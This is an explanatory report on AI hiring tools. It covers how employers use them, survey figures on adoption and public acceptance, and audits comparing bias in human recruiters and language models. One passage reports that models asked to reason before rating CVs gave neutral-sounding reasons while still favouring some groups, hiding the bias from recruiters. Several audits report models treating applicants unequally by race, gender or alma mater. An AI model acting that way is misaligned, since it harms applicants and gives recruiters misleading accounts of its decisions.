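# AI hiring tools: how the public weighs fairness, transparency and dignity when asked whether to use them

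## What are AI hiring tools, and what are people asked to decide about them?

An AI hiring tool is software that uses statistical or machine-learning methods to find, sort, score, interview or select job applicants. Many of these tools learn from the records of earlier applicants. They find patterns that distinguish the people an employer hired, or those who did well afterwards, and look for the same patterns in new applicants. Others use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to assess how well a CV matches a job description. Employers use these tools mainly to save time. In a February 2025 survey by SHRM, the US professional association for human resources (HR), 89% of HR staff whose organisations used AI in recruiting said it saved time or made them more efficient, but only 24% said it had made them better at identifying the best candidates.

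Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) described the use of AI in hiring as common. It noted that some people doubted the tools' fairness and accuracy, while others thought they were an improvement on human recruiters.

### From advert to offer

AI may play a part in an application for a customer-service job at a large retailer before the applicant knows the job exists. An advertising system uses the advert and the job site's data on its users, such as their location and past searches, to select who sees the advert. Search tools scan CV databases and professional profiles and give the recruiter a list of people to approach. Often a language model has written the advert too. SHRM found that among US organisations using AI in recruiting, 66% used it to write job descriptions, 44% to screen CVs and 32% to automate candidate searches.

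Screening is the early stage at which an employer narrows applications down to those it will consider further. The software splits each CV into fields (jobs, dates, qualifications, skills), compares them with the job description or with earlier hires, and produces a score or a pass or fail. Some filters are much simpler than "AI" suggests, such as a rule that rejects anyone without the right to work in the country. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, points out that simple algorithms and complex AI systems can both make decisions about people, and a rejected applicant usually can't tell which was used. Other tools assess more than qualifications. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US HR staff by a firm that sells CV-writing software, 51% said their employer used AI to flag "risky" candidates, such as job-hoppers or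 people with gaps in their employment.

Applicants may then take a test. The tool uses their answers to a questionnaire, or their moves in a short computer game, to score their skills or personality traits. These scores are inferences about what someone is like, which goes further than checking what they have done.

In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera with no interviewer present. Software transcribes and scores the answers, and some products have also analysed voice or facial expression. In an AI-led interview, a chatbot or synthetic voice asks the questions and follows up on the replies, and the recruiter gets a transcript, a summary and usually a rating. Both kinds are much less common than CV screening. In a June 2026 survey by Resume Genius, another CV-software firm, 58% of US hiring managers said they used AI to screen CVs and 18% said they used it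 to help with video interviews. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025) reports higher figures from an August 2025 Resume.org survey, 79% for CV review and 34% for interviews, but only among companies that already used AI in hiring.

A ranking tool then combines the results of the earlier stages into one ordered list. Ranking tools do not always predict success in the job. The ICO lists some that estimate how likely a candidate is to get through the recruiter's own selection process. Such a tool can be very accurate and still only reproduce the recruiter's preferences.

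People generally still make the final job offer, even where recruiters use AI for early screening, according to People Matters' *52% of recruiters use AI tools*, an account of a report by the recruitment-software firm Willo. So when software acts alone in hiring, it mostly rejects applicants early and in large numbers.

Applicants also use AI. Hirevue sells interview software, and its *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) describes candidates using AI to polish CVs and prepare for interviews. In the Resume Genius survey, 58% of hiring managers had received AI-generated CVs or cover letters. The ICO adds that employers now receive more applications, which may not fully reflect the applicants. This gives employers another reason to automate.

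### Who has the last word

The same scoring software can sit inside very different arrangements. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, put three of them to American job seekers:

- **AI suggests, a person decides.** The recruiter has every application, each with a score or recommendation beside it, and may ignore the score.
- **AI screens, a person decides among the rest.** The software removes some applicants, and the recruiter chooses from those who remain.
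- **AI decides alone.** No person takes a meaningful part, which makes the result a solely automated decision.

Wang and colleagues count the first two arrangements as human involvement because a person makes the final choice in both. That is a fair description of the process from the employer's side. But for an applicant whom the software screens out, the second arrangement is no different from the third, because no one reads the application in either.

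How often each arrangement occurs is hard to establish. In a survey of hiring managers covered by CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 32% said AI recommends or ranks candidates while people make all final decisions, 22% kept it to administrative work, 19% said it screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and 6% let it advance or reject candidates with limited human review. By those answers, about a quarter of hiring managers let software reject candidates, but the figure was 65% in a MyPerfectResume survey. Both surveys asked people who hire for a living, so the 40-point gap suggests that many would answer differently depending on how the question described a rejection.

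British evidence suggests that employers may not know when their tools are making decisions. In the government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026), only 5% of businesses that use AI reported having any tool that makes decisions without human involvement, for hiring or anything else. During 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers it thought likely to be using automated recruitment tools and reviewed how they used them. Most considered it unlikely that they were making automated decisions in the legal sense, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were. Because the ICO selected these employers deliberately, the proportion can't be applied to the whole economy, but it does give reason to distrust the 5% figure. A tool designed to support a decision can in effect make it, as when a recruiter opens only the top 20 names on a ranked list of 2,000 and so lets the ranking reject the rest.

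### How many employers use AI in hiring

Published figures for the United States range from 18% to 87%. The lower figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper with nationally representative data on firms, and the higher from Resume Genius.

| Source | Fieldwork | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume Genius | June 2026 | Hiring managers and hiring team members | AI in at least one part of recruitment, including writing adverts and scheduling | 87% |
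| MyPerfectResume | March 2026 | HR staff involved in hiring | AI in hiring decisions | 73% |
| HR Tech Feed (Resume.org survey) | August 2025 | Workers who know their company's hiring practices | AI to support hiring | 57% |
| SHRM | December 2025 | HR professionals | AI in recruiting | 27% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms | AI in any business function | 18% |

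If 18% of firms use AI for anything, 73% of firms can't be using it to make hiring decisions. Firm size explains part of the gap. Big firms are more likely to adopt AI and employ more hiring managers, and the Census Bureau economists' figure rises to 32% when they weight firms by employment. Some hiring managers presumably also use a chatbot that their firm never formally adopted, a pattern the same paper finds among workers generally. The three highest figures are also less trustworthy because they come from companies that sell CV-writing help to job seekers, and Resume Genius gives its sample as 1,500 in one place and 1,000 in another.

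SHRM's 27% is probably the most useful number, since it concerns recruiting specifically and comes from people who would know. However, SHRM did not weight the sample, which excludes firms with no HR staff. An earlier SHRM figure, 51% for early 2025, still circulates. It can't be a share of all organisations, because only 43% in the same survey used AI in HR at all. If it is a share of that 43%, about 22% of organisations were using AI in recruiting at the time, and the rise to 27% looks modest.

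How common AI hiring tools appear to be also depends on how AI is defined. *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, a 2023 Rutgers University survey by Liu, Eaton and colleagues, excluded basic aids, such as spreadsheets, that do not fundamentally change how people decide. Counting all software that filters candidates gives a very different picture. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, in which over nine in ten firms with any kind of recruitment software used it to sort or weed out candidates. Some of that filtering is machine learning and some is a keyword search.

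In *Rise of AI in Recruitment Creating Trust Gap Between Employers and Jobseekers*, Gentle quotes a figure from the CIPD, the professional body for HR, that 31% of UK organisations use AI in recruitment, up from 16% in 2022. The figure probably comes from the CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning report 2024* (2024) and, if so, is already old. The ONS, the national statistics office, found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees were using some kind of AI in June 2026, nearly three times the share in late 2023. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 26% of businesses that used AI or planned to named HR as one of the areas, as did 53% of the large businesses among them.

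The most consistent finding is that larger employers are more likely to use AI. SHRM found that 60% of US organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in their HR departments, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also receive far more applications each, so a job seeker's chance of encountering an AI hiring tool is likely to be well above the share of employers that have one. We can only guess how far above, because these surveys counted employers or their staff, not applications.

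### Three questions that sound like one

The question "Should we adopt AI in hiring?" means different things to citizens, employers and applicants. Citizens consider whether society should allow it, a decision that would bind every employer and mostly affect strangers. Employers decide whether to buy it, weighing cost, the quality of hires, legal risk and whether good candidates will withdraw. Applicants decide whether to accept it, often with no alternative except not applying.

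Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. A person might think the law should permit AI interviews and still refuse to sit one. Another might want strict limits in general but prefer the software for themselves because prejudiced interviewers have cost them jobs. In Pew's 2023 survey, most Americans, answering as citizens, opposed AI making final hiring decisions. About two-thirds, answering as applicants, would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make those decisions. The two questions also differ in how much authority the AI has, so the answers should not be treated as measures of the same attitude. Wang and colleagues note that people subject to a decision react differently from observers, and that the main earlier experiments comparing human and algorithmic decision-makers asked observers.

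Whether employers use AI hiring tools depends partly on whether applicants accept them. When SHRM asked HR professionals to imagine that there were no technical obstacles, 72% still expected something to prevent the full automation of their department. Of these, 87% cited the preferences of the people HR serves, including job applicants.

Much the same considerations come up whichever question people are answering:

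| | Consideration | The argument |
|---|---|---|
| For | Consistency | Every applicant faces the same criteria, whatever the recruiter's mood |
| For | Speed | Software gets through thousands of applications, and people hear back sooner |
| For | Accuracy | Data on past hires may predict performance better than a recruiter's impression |
| For | Less human prejudice | Software does not warm to people who resemble the interviewer |
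| Against | Missed potential | Good people with unusual histories do not fit the pattern |
| Against | Built-in bias | A tool that learns from past hiring repeats past discrimination |
| Against | Secrecy | Applicants do not know that software judged them, or on what grounds |
| Against | Impersonality | Someone who took trouble over an application gets no person's attention |
| Against | Lack of recourse | After a rejection there is nobody to correct or persuade |

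Some of these are conflicting claims of fact. Researchers can test whether software is less prejudiced than recruiters or prejudiced in the same way. But a person could object to secrecy, impersonality and lack of recourse even if every decision the software made were correct.

Those objections concern procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result. Psychologists have two explanations of why people care about it. One is that a hearing or an appeal helps to catch mistakes. The other is that people infer their standing from how they are treated, and being heard is a mark of respect. Wang and colleagues cite research in which having a say made people judge a decision fairer even when it came too late to change anything, which is hard to explain by the practical benefit alone.

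Researchers have used several methods to ask the public whether AI hiring tools should be used, and each method shows something different. An opinion poll with a representative sample can show how many people choose each answer, but only for the time it was taken and the wording it used. A survey experiment randomly varies a feature of the tool, such as whether an applicant can appeal, so it can show how much that feature changes people's answers, though not necessarily what the majority wants. In a citizens' jury, a small cross-section of the public hears evidence for several days, deliberates and votes. This can show what people conclude after they have had time to learn and argue, but a jury has too few members to show how many others would agree.

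## How much AI in hiring does the public accept, and what reasons do people give?

Most people in the United States and Britain do not want AI to make hiring decisions, although roughly a quarter to a third would accept it as an aid to human recruiters.

The newest American figures come from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey series led by Rutgers University researchers, who questioned 5,154 adults in July 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions, while fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision. Fewer than one in ten would also leave decisions about loans, college admission, parole or priority for medical procedures to AI alone. For each of the five decisions, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved.

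YouGov asked people in Britain on 30 July 2026 whether it was acceptable for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles". The Global Recruiter's *Majority think AI job sift is ‘unacceptable’* (2026) reports that 64% said it was unacceptable and 26% acceptable. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* gives the sample size as 4,926 adults. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was complaining about AI sifting of applications at about the same time, and some respondents may have had that in mind.

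Pew Research Center's survey is older but much more detailed. Pew questioned 11,004 American adults in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

| Pollster | What people judged | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | AI making the final hiring decision | 7% | 71% | 22% |
| Pew Research Center | AI reviewing job applications | 28% | 41% | 30% |
| Pew Research Center | Applying to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions | 32% | 66% | No such option |
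| YouGov | AI helping to narrow down applicants | 26% | 64% | About 10% |

### Why opposition ranges from 41% to 71%

Public opposition depends heavily on the stage of hiring. In Pew's survey, opposition was 30 points higher for AI making the final decision than for AI reviewing applications. This is the clearest evidence because the same people answered both questions in one survey, with the same answer options. But "reviewing" is vague, and some people may have imagined software that sorts CVs for a recruiter, while others imagined software that rejects applicants before a recruiter sees them. YouGov's phrase "narrow down" makes it clearer that some applicants will be eliminated, which may be one reason more people objected.

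More people also gave no opinion in Pew's survey, where 30% were not sure about AI reviewing applications, three times the share in YouGov's. Excluding them raises opposition to 59% in Pew's survey and 71% in YouGov's, and narrows the gap from 23 points to 12. About half of the apparent difference between Americans in 2022 and Britons in 2026 comes from people who were undecided.

Approval varies much less. Pew found that 28% favoured AI reviewing applications, YouGov found that 26% thought it acceptable for AI to help narrow them down, and Rutgers found that 34% would let AI assist. These results are within eight points of one another, even though the three questions were different and were asked in two countries over almost four years. The share of people who accept AI help in hiring therefore looks fairly well established, but it is much harder to say how many of the rest are firmly opposed.

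Pew's question about applying for a job had no "not sure" option, so almost everyone had to choose. Comparing the answers shows that at least a quarter of American adults did not oppose AI review of applications but would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Some of them had probably been unsure about AI review and chose the cautious answer here. Others may have thought that helping to make a decision meant something more serious than reading CVs. Pew also asked only whether people would want to apply, and saying no in a survey has no consequences. Some of the 66% who said no would presumably apply if they needed the job.

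A longer list of answers can make the public look more permissive. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 1,500 Swiss adults in 2022 and about 1,500 in 2023. Respondents chose the best way to make seven kinds of decision, such as selecting whom to interview from their CVs: AI alone, AI with a person checking, a person advised by AI, or a person alone. In 2023 about 40% wanted a person alone to make high-impact decisions, a category in which the researchers included hiring, so a majority would accept some AI. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than 44% would let AI either decide or assist. The Swiss may be more relaxed about AI, but two of their four options also combined a person with AI, and people who are unsure often choose something in the middle.

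The introductions people read before the question may also have affected their answers. Pew first told people that some employers were using AI in hiring, in evaluations "or even to do jobs humans used to do". This reminder of job losses may have made some people less favorable to AI. Baumann and colleagues defined AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions, gave examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, and told people to disregard the superhuman machines of science fiction. Each team gave all its respondents the same introduction, so we can't tell how much it affected the answers.

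### The reasons people give

Pew asked people whether they would want to apply, then asked for their main reason in their own words. It reported the reasons separately for the 7,017 people who were unwilling and the 3,754 who were willing. The unwilling group is about twice as large, so 10% of it represents about twice as many Americans as 10% of the willing group. The last column of this table converts the figures to shares of all adults.

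| Main reason | Share of the group | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| **Would not want to apply (66% of adults)** | | |
| AI would miss the human side of hiring | 44% | 29% |
| AI makes mistakes or screens out qualified people | 10% | 7% |
| General distrust of AI or technology | 5% | 3% |
| They would be at a disadvantage | 4% | 3% |
| They know too little about AI | 3% | 2% |
| Bias, unfair treatment or discrimination | 3% | 2% |
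| No reason given | 31% | 20% |
| **Would want to apply (32% of adults)** | | |
| AI would be objective or fair | 28% | 9% |
| AI would not stop them, or they do not care | 14% | 4% |
| AI would be thorough and accurate | 9% | 3% |
| They would benefit personally | 4% | 1% |
| AI saves time | 4% | 1% |
| No reason given | 29% | 9% |

The lack of a human side is by far the most common reason people give for being willing or unwilling. Nearly two-thirds of the unwilling people who gave a reason mentioned it. Among all adults, about three times as many mentioned it as mentioned the hope of fair treatment.

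However, the category mixes two objections that have different implications. The first is that AI would judge people badly. A man in his sixties told Pew that it would overlook patience, compassion and kindness, and a woman who tended bar doubted that it would recognise the social skills her job required. Better software could in principle answer both concerns. The second objection is to how applicants are treated, which greater accuracy would not change. A woman in her thirties would not want to decide about a company without meeting the employer and being "personally selected".

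Pew did not count these objections separately, and they also appear under other headings. One man complained that to AI "I'm not a person, just a series of keywords". Pew quoted him as an example of concern about design flaws, but he seems at least as bothered by how the process treats him. So the 44% does not measure how many people care about dignity for its own sake.

When Pew asked people to compare AI with humans on particular hiring tasks, they were most sceptical about AI's ability to judge character and promise. Pew found that 44% expected AI to do worse than humans at seeing potential in applicants who do not perfectly fit the job description, while 17% expected it to do better. For predicting who would work well with colleagues, the figures were 43% and 13%. Views were more evenly split on identifying well-qualified applicants, with 27% expecting AI to do better, 23% worse and 26%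 about the same. This suggests that many people who want to keep the human side of hiring have a practical worry that AI will overlook qualities a CV leaves out.

Few people give bias as their main reason for refusing. About 9% of adults would apply because they expect AI to be objective or fair, and only 2% would stay away mainly because they expect it to discriminate. Pew asked only for the main reason, so the 2% leaves out people who worry about bias but worry more about something else. When Pew asked about bias directly, 10% of adults said that racial bias in hiring was a problem and that more AI would make it worse. Believing that AI is fair often doesn't persuade people to apply. Since 47% of adults thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way and only 32% would want to apply, at least one adult in eight held the first view but would not want to apply.

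Employers use AI hiring tools mainly to save time, but only about 1% of American adults named speed as a reason to apply to an employer that uses them. One who did, a woman in her twenties, had once had to sort through thousands of applications herself.

Willingness to apply does not always mean approval. One woman in Pew's survey said she would apply "because I need a job" and had little choice. Pew grouped her with the 14% of willing people who said that AI would not stop them or did not matter to them. Another 4% of willing people thought humans should stay involved. The 32% who would want to apply is therefore a generous estimate of how many people like the use of AI in hiring.

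### What people know, and what they want to be told

Many respondents must have known little about AI in hiring when they gave these opinions. In Pew's survey, 61% of adults had heard nothing about employers using it, 32% had heard a little and 7% a lot. Even among people who had applied for a job in the previous year, only about half had heard anything.

| Heard about AI in hiring | Favour AI review of applications | Oppose | Not sure |
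|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 41% | 37% |
| A little | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| A lot | 43% | 44% | 13% |

Pew notes that people who had heard more about AI in hiring were more supportive of it. They were also less likely to be unsure, but about as likely to be opposed. Among those who had heard a lot, 72% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, compared with 69% of those who had heard nothing. These figures don't support the idea that opposition comes from ignorance and that publicity would reduce it. Pew's data can't show whether learning about the tools changes anyone's mind, because people who follow the subject differ in other ways, such as having more education.

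Awareness is presumably higher now. Rutgers found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool by summer 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. But using a chatbot teaches people little about how an employer sifts CVs, and perhaps not much about AI. When the researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, about what random guessing would produce. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

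In the same survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. No other proposal about AI in hiring in these polls had nearly as much support. Almost identical shares wanted companies to tell customers and schools to tell students, so the demand is not specific to hiring. The question mentioned no drawbacks to disclosure, which made it easy to agree with.

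Many of the 76% who want disclosure would not accept AI in hiring even if it were disclosed. Fewer than 44% of adults would allow AI any part in hiring decisions, so at least 32% must want disclosure but not be willing to allow the AI. A notice on the application form would give them the disclosure they want without addressing their main objection.

People rarely mentioned secrecy when they gave Pew their reasons in their own words. None of Pew's categories covers being assessed without knowing it or having nobody to appeal to. Most people had never heard of AI being used in hiring and may not have thought about either problem. Spontaneous answers show what comes to mind first, and people may care a good deal about other things once someone mentions them.

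### Who answered

Pew recruits its survey panel mainly by writing to randomly chosen addresses and provides a tablet to people without internet access, so nearly every adult has some chance of taking part. Most people invited never answer, and the cumulative response rate is only 4%, but Pew weights the results to match the population and reports a margin of sampling error of 1.4 points. The Rutgers researchers used an online market-research company. They set quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region, then reweighted the answers for factors including education and internet use. This is a respectable method, but people who sign up for online surveys may still be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours. In Pew's data, people who knew more about AI in hiring viewed it more favourably. If online panels are biased on this subject, they probably overstate acceptance.

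Job seekers seem more wary of AI in hiring than other people. In Pew's survey, 46% of people who had applied for a job in the past year opposed AI review of applications, against 40% of those who had not. A poll by the American Staffing Association, ASA (2023), found a wider gap when it asked about bias. Among employed adults looking for a new job, 49% thought AI screening tools were more prone to bias than human recruiters, compared with 29% of those with no plans to move. The job-seeking group had only 157 people, but a 20-point difference is probably too large to be chance. Because general polls mostly reach people who are not looking for work, they may understate how much the people directly affected object.

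Surveys by companies that sell recruitment services deserve less weight on this subject too, and their headlines can overstate their findings. In November 2026 the career-services firm Careerminds published a survey of 1,000 full-time British workers about first interviews run by AI. The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026) reports that 69% were "uneasy", but that includes the 24.5% who said it would depend on the role or the salary. Without them the figure is 45%, made up of 33% who would go ahead but feel uncomfortable and 11% who would withdraw.

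Other commercial surveys have vaguer questions. HCAMag's *'Not a chatbot': People want people in charge of hiring* covers one by Staffmark, a staffing group, in which over 3,000 workers placed their ideal hiring process on a scale from all-digital (0) to all-human (100). The average was 71. That average could reflect a mild preference shared by nearly everyone or a split between enthusiasts for digital hiring and people who want no technology at all, and "digital" covers much more than AI. Salivio (2026), in *UK jobseekers use AI in applications, but trust humans*, describes a survey by the recruitment firm Omni RMS in which 42% of 739 candidates said they trusted human-led recruitment more than AI-supported processes. The headline therefore describes a large minority of the candidates.

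Samples of active job seekers can also give a misleading idea of what the public has experienced. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), for example, is based on 2,950 active job seekers. In its announcement, Greenhouse also reports that most candidates want better AI rather than less of it, but the company sells hiring software and has a commercial interest in that finding.

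ThriveMap, which sells pre-hire assessments, reported in June 2026 that 41% of people in the UK wanted humans alone to select candidates, 32% would let AI support the decision and 14% would let AI make it (The Global Recruiter, *Less than one in four people think AI to screen and select*, 2026). This vendor's survey is more believable because its results broadly agree with the independent Rutgers results, though ThriveMap found more people willing to let AI decide.

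### Has acceptance fallen?

TechRadar reported YouGov's result under the line "The tide is turning against AI-assisted hiring practices". One poll can't show a change in opinion over time. Opposition was 41% in Pew's 2022 survey and 64% in YouGov's 2026 poll, but the two differ in country, wording and share of undecided people. Any of these differences could produce a gap even if opinion hadn't changed. Pew also warns against directly comparing its 2022 survey with its 2017 question about applying for jobs where a computer program made the hiring decisions, because the wording differs.

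Baumann and colleagues asked two representative Swiss samples the same questions, with the same definition of AI, 17 months apart. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who found it "not acceptable at all" for AI to decide rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted a person alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Hiring was among the least accepted uses both times. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the researchers link the fall in acceptance to the surge of attention that followed. That is plausible, but two surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of everything else that happened in those months.

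The Swiss comparison ends in August 2023. Since then, Rutgers has found that Americans are using AI much more, and the share who say they are angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest hardly changed, at 46%. These findings are about AI in general, so the rise in anger doesn't necessarily mean people have changed their minds about CV screening.

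## Would AI treat applicants more fairly than human recruiters?

Human recruiters and AI hiring tools both treat some groups of applicants unequally, and which does worse depends on the tool. Large US employers are less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. In a recent audit of 14 language models, the oldest model had a gap of about the same size, but in the newer ones the gap had disappeared or reversed. The largest study of a tool that employers actually used found racial gaps in a minority of jobs. It also found that the tool had rejected some people for every job they applied for.

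### Two arguments that can both be right

Americans are fairly optimistic that AI could reduce bias in hiring. In a Pew Research Center survey, 47% of American adults thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants in the same way, while 15% thought it would be worse. In the same survey, 79% considered racial and ethnic bias in hiring a problem. Of those, 53% expected it to improve if employers used AI more, 13% expected it to get worse and 32% expected no change.

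Black adults were more worried about bias than White adults and had less confidence in AI. Pew found that 64% of Black adults called racial bias in hiring a major problem, compared with 30% of White adults. Only 38% of Black adults thought AI would be better than humans at treating applicants alike, compared with 49% of White adults. Still, among Black adults who saw bias in hiring as a problem, 47% expected AI to help and 20% expected it to do harm.

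Two people who explained their answers disagreed about whether AI would reduce bias. A woman in her seventies thought a properly informed AI could remove the personal bias of whoever would otherwise decide. A man in his twenties said that AI learns from real-world data and so "perpetuates the biases we have in human decision-making".

A hiring tool can treat all applicants the same way and still disadvantage some groups. Suppose software deducts points from anyone who has been out of work for a year. It applies the rule to every applicant, with a consistency no team of recruiters could promise, but the rule disadvantages women more if they are more likely to have taken time off to raise children. Pew's question about treating applicants "in the same way" therefore measures how many people expect AI to be consistent, and some of them may still doubt that the results would be fair.

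### How employers treat equally qualified applicants

Researchers measure discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that are equally good but carry different names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 such applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company and sent each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other. They assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain the results.

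Employers contacted 24% of these applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25 contacts per 100 applications to 23. Male and female applicants did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants who appeared to be over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be contacted.

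Racial discrimination was concentrated in certain companies. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that were very likely to be discriminating. Gaps were much smaller at companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers. This suggests that discrimination is worse where many local managers each decide in their own way, which gives some support to the argument for a single standard.

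Hiring discrimination also occurs outside the United States and on grounds other than race. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. It also cites an analysis that found discrimination against disabled, older and less attractive applicants to be at least as severe.

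These experiments measure hiring as employers practise it, and some of the 108 companies probably used screening software, so the 2.1-point gap is not a pure measure of human prejudice. Kline and colleagues doubt that software explains the differences between companies, because the gaps varied little between the systems that ran the companies' application websites.

### How bias gets into software

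The best-known example of a prejudiced hiring tool is one that Amazon built and abandoned. According to *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020), Amazon created the tool in 2014 using ten years of data on its own workforce, which was mostly male. The tool learned to associate being a woman with failure, and gave lower scores to CVs that contained phrases such as "women's college".

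Past decisions are the most direct source of bias. Software that learns from an employer's records uses past decisions, such as whom to hire or promote, as the right answers, which engineers call labels. If managers used to turn down good women, software that reproduces their decisions accurately will turn down similar women. A label that seems neutral can have the same effect. Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*, give the example of predicting how long someone will stay in the job. If women have tended to leave sooner, perhaps because the employer treated them badly, the software will score women lower.

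Deleting gender from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other details, such as a first name, a college or a sports team, can reveal it. Even if no programmer points these details out, the software learns during training to give weight to anything that helps it match past decisions. If gender influenced those decisions, that includes details that reveal gender.

Even if no manager was ever prejudiced, bias can also arise when a group is largely missing from the data. With few examples, the software has little basis for telling strong applicants in that group from weak ones. It may rely on a crude signal, such as which university someone attended, and give low scores to qualified people from groups that mostly study elsewhere.

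Language models can acquire bias less directly. An employer can ask one to rate CVs without giving it any records of past hiring, but the model has already learned associations between names, jobs and personal qualities from an enormous amount of text. Its developers have then trained it further to behave acceptably, which may weaken those associations or overcorrect for them. Nobody can predict which applicants such a model will favour, so researchers have to test it.

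### What tests of language models find

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of the Kline experiment, with 14 language models in place of employers. Using about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs, they created 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They compared men and women in the same way for 13 of the models.

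| Who decided | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large US employers (Kline and colleagues) | 2.1 points in favour of White names | None on average |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points in favour of White names | 1.9 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.8 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point in favour of Black names | 2.1 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

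GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, had almost exactly the same racial gap as the employers. None of the 13 later models clearly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be chance given how many models the researchers tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected and then brought them closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but one model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend, and the audit didn't test the cause.

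These results fit neither lay argument well. Names influenced most of the models, contrary to what people who expect machines to be impartial might hope, but most of the models did not simply repeat the prejudice in their data.

A model that looks fair in a simple test may be biased in use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested several leading models on CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, with instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, interview rates differed minimally between groups. When the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

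Karvonen and Marks found that models still showed bias when CVs had no names but listed membership of a university's alumni network. Some CVs listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, the reasons sounded neutral, so a recruiter who read them would not have noticed anything wrong.

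The same researchers found a more reliable remedy than instructions. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between Black and White candidates, and between men and women. Whenever the model read a new CV, they shifted that part of its activity to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps usually fell below one point and never exceeded 2.5. Employers that rent a commercial model generally can't do this because they have no access to its internal activity.

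The direction of bias can also change with the task. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, estimated $899 more for the male version. Yet none of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias clearly favoured men for an interview. A model might therefore favour a woman for an interview and then suggest a lower salary for her.

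Part of the salary gap came from the wording of the CVs. The male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in those terms. When both versions used the same adjectives, the name, title and pronouns alone still produced a salary gap in some models. Where that gap was clear, it was between a third and three-fifths of the original one.

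Other audits disagree with one another. Keita and colleagues cite one audit of about 361,000 CVs in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men, and another in which three ranking models favoured female names in only 11% of cases. Some of this disagreement may come from how the tests were designed. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that rank applicants can react as strongly to trivial edits as to signs of race or gender. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) concludes that an audit's design can affect its results about as much as demographic bias does. An employer therefore learns little from a published audit unless the audit tested the model the employer uses, with similar instructions, on the same task.

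### The four-fifths rule

As a standard first check for whether a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, US regulators divide that group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the result is below 0.80, or four-fifths, the procedure may have what the law calls an adverse impact.

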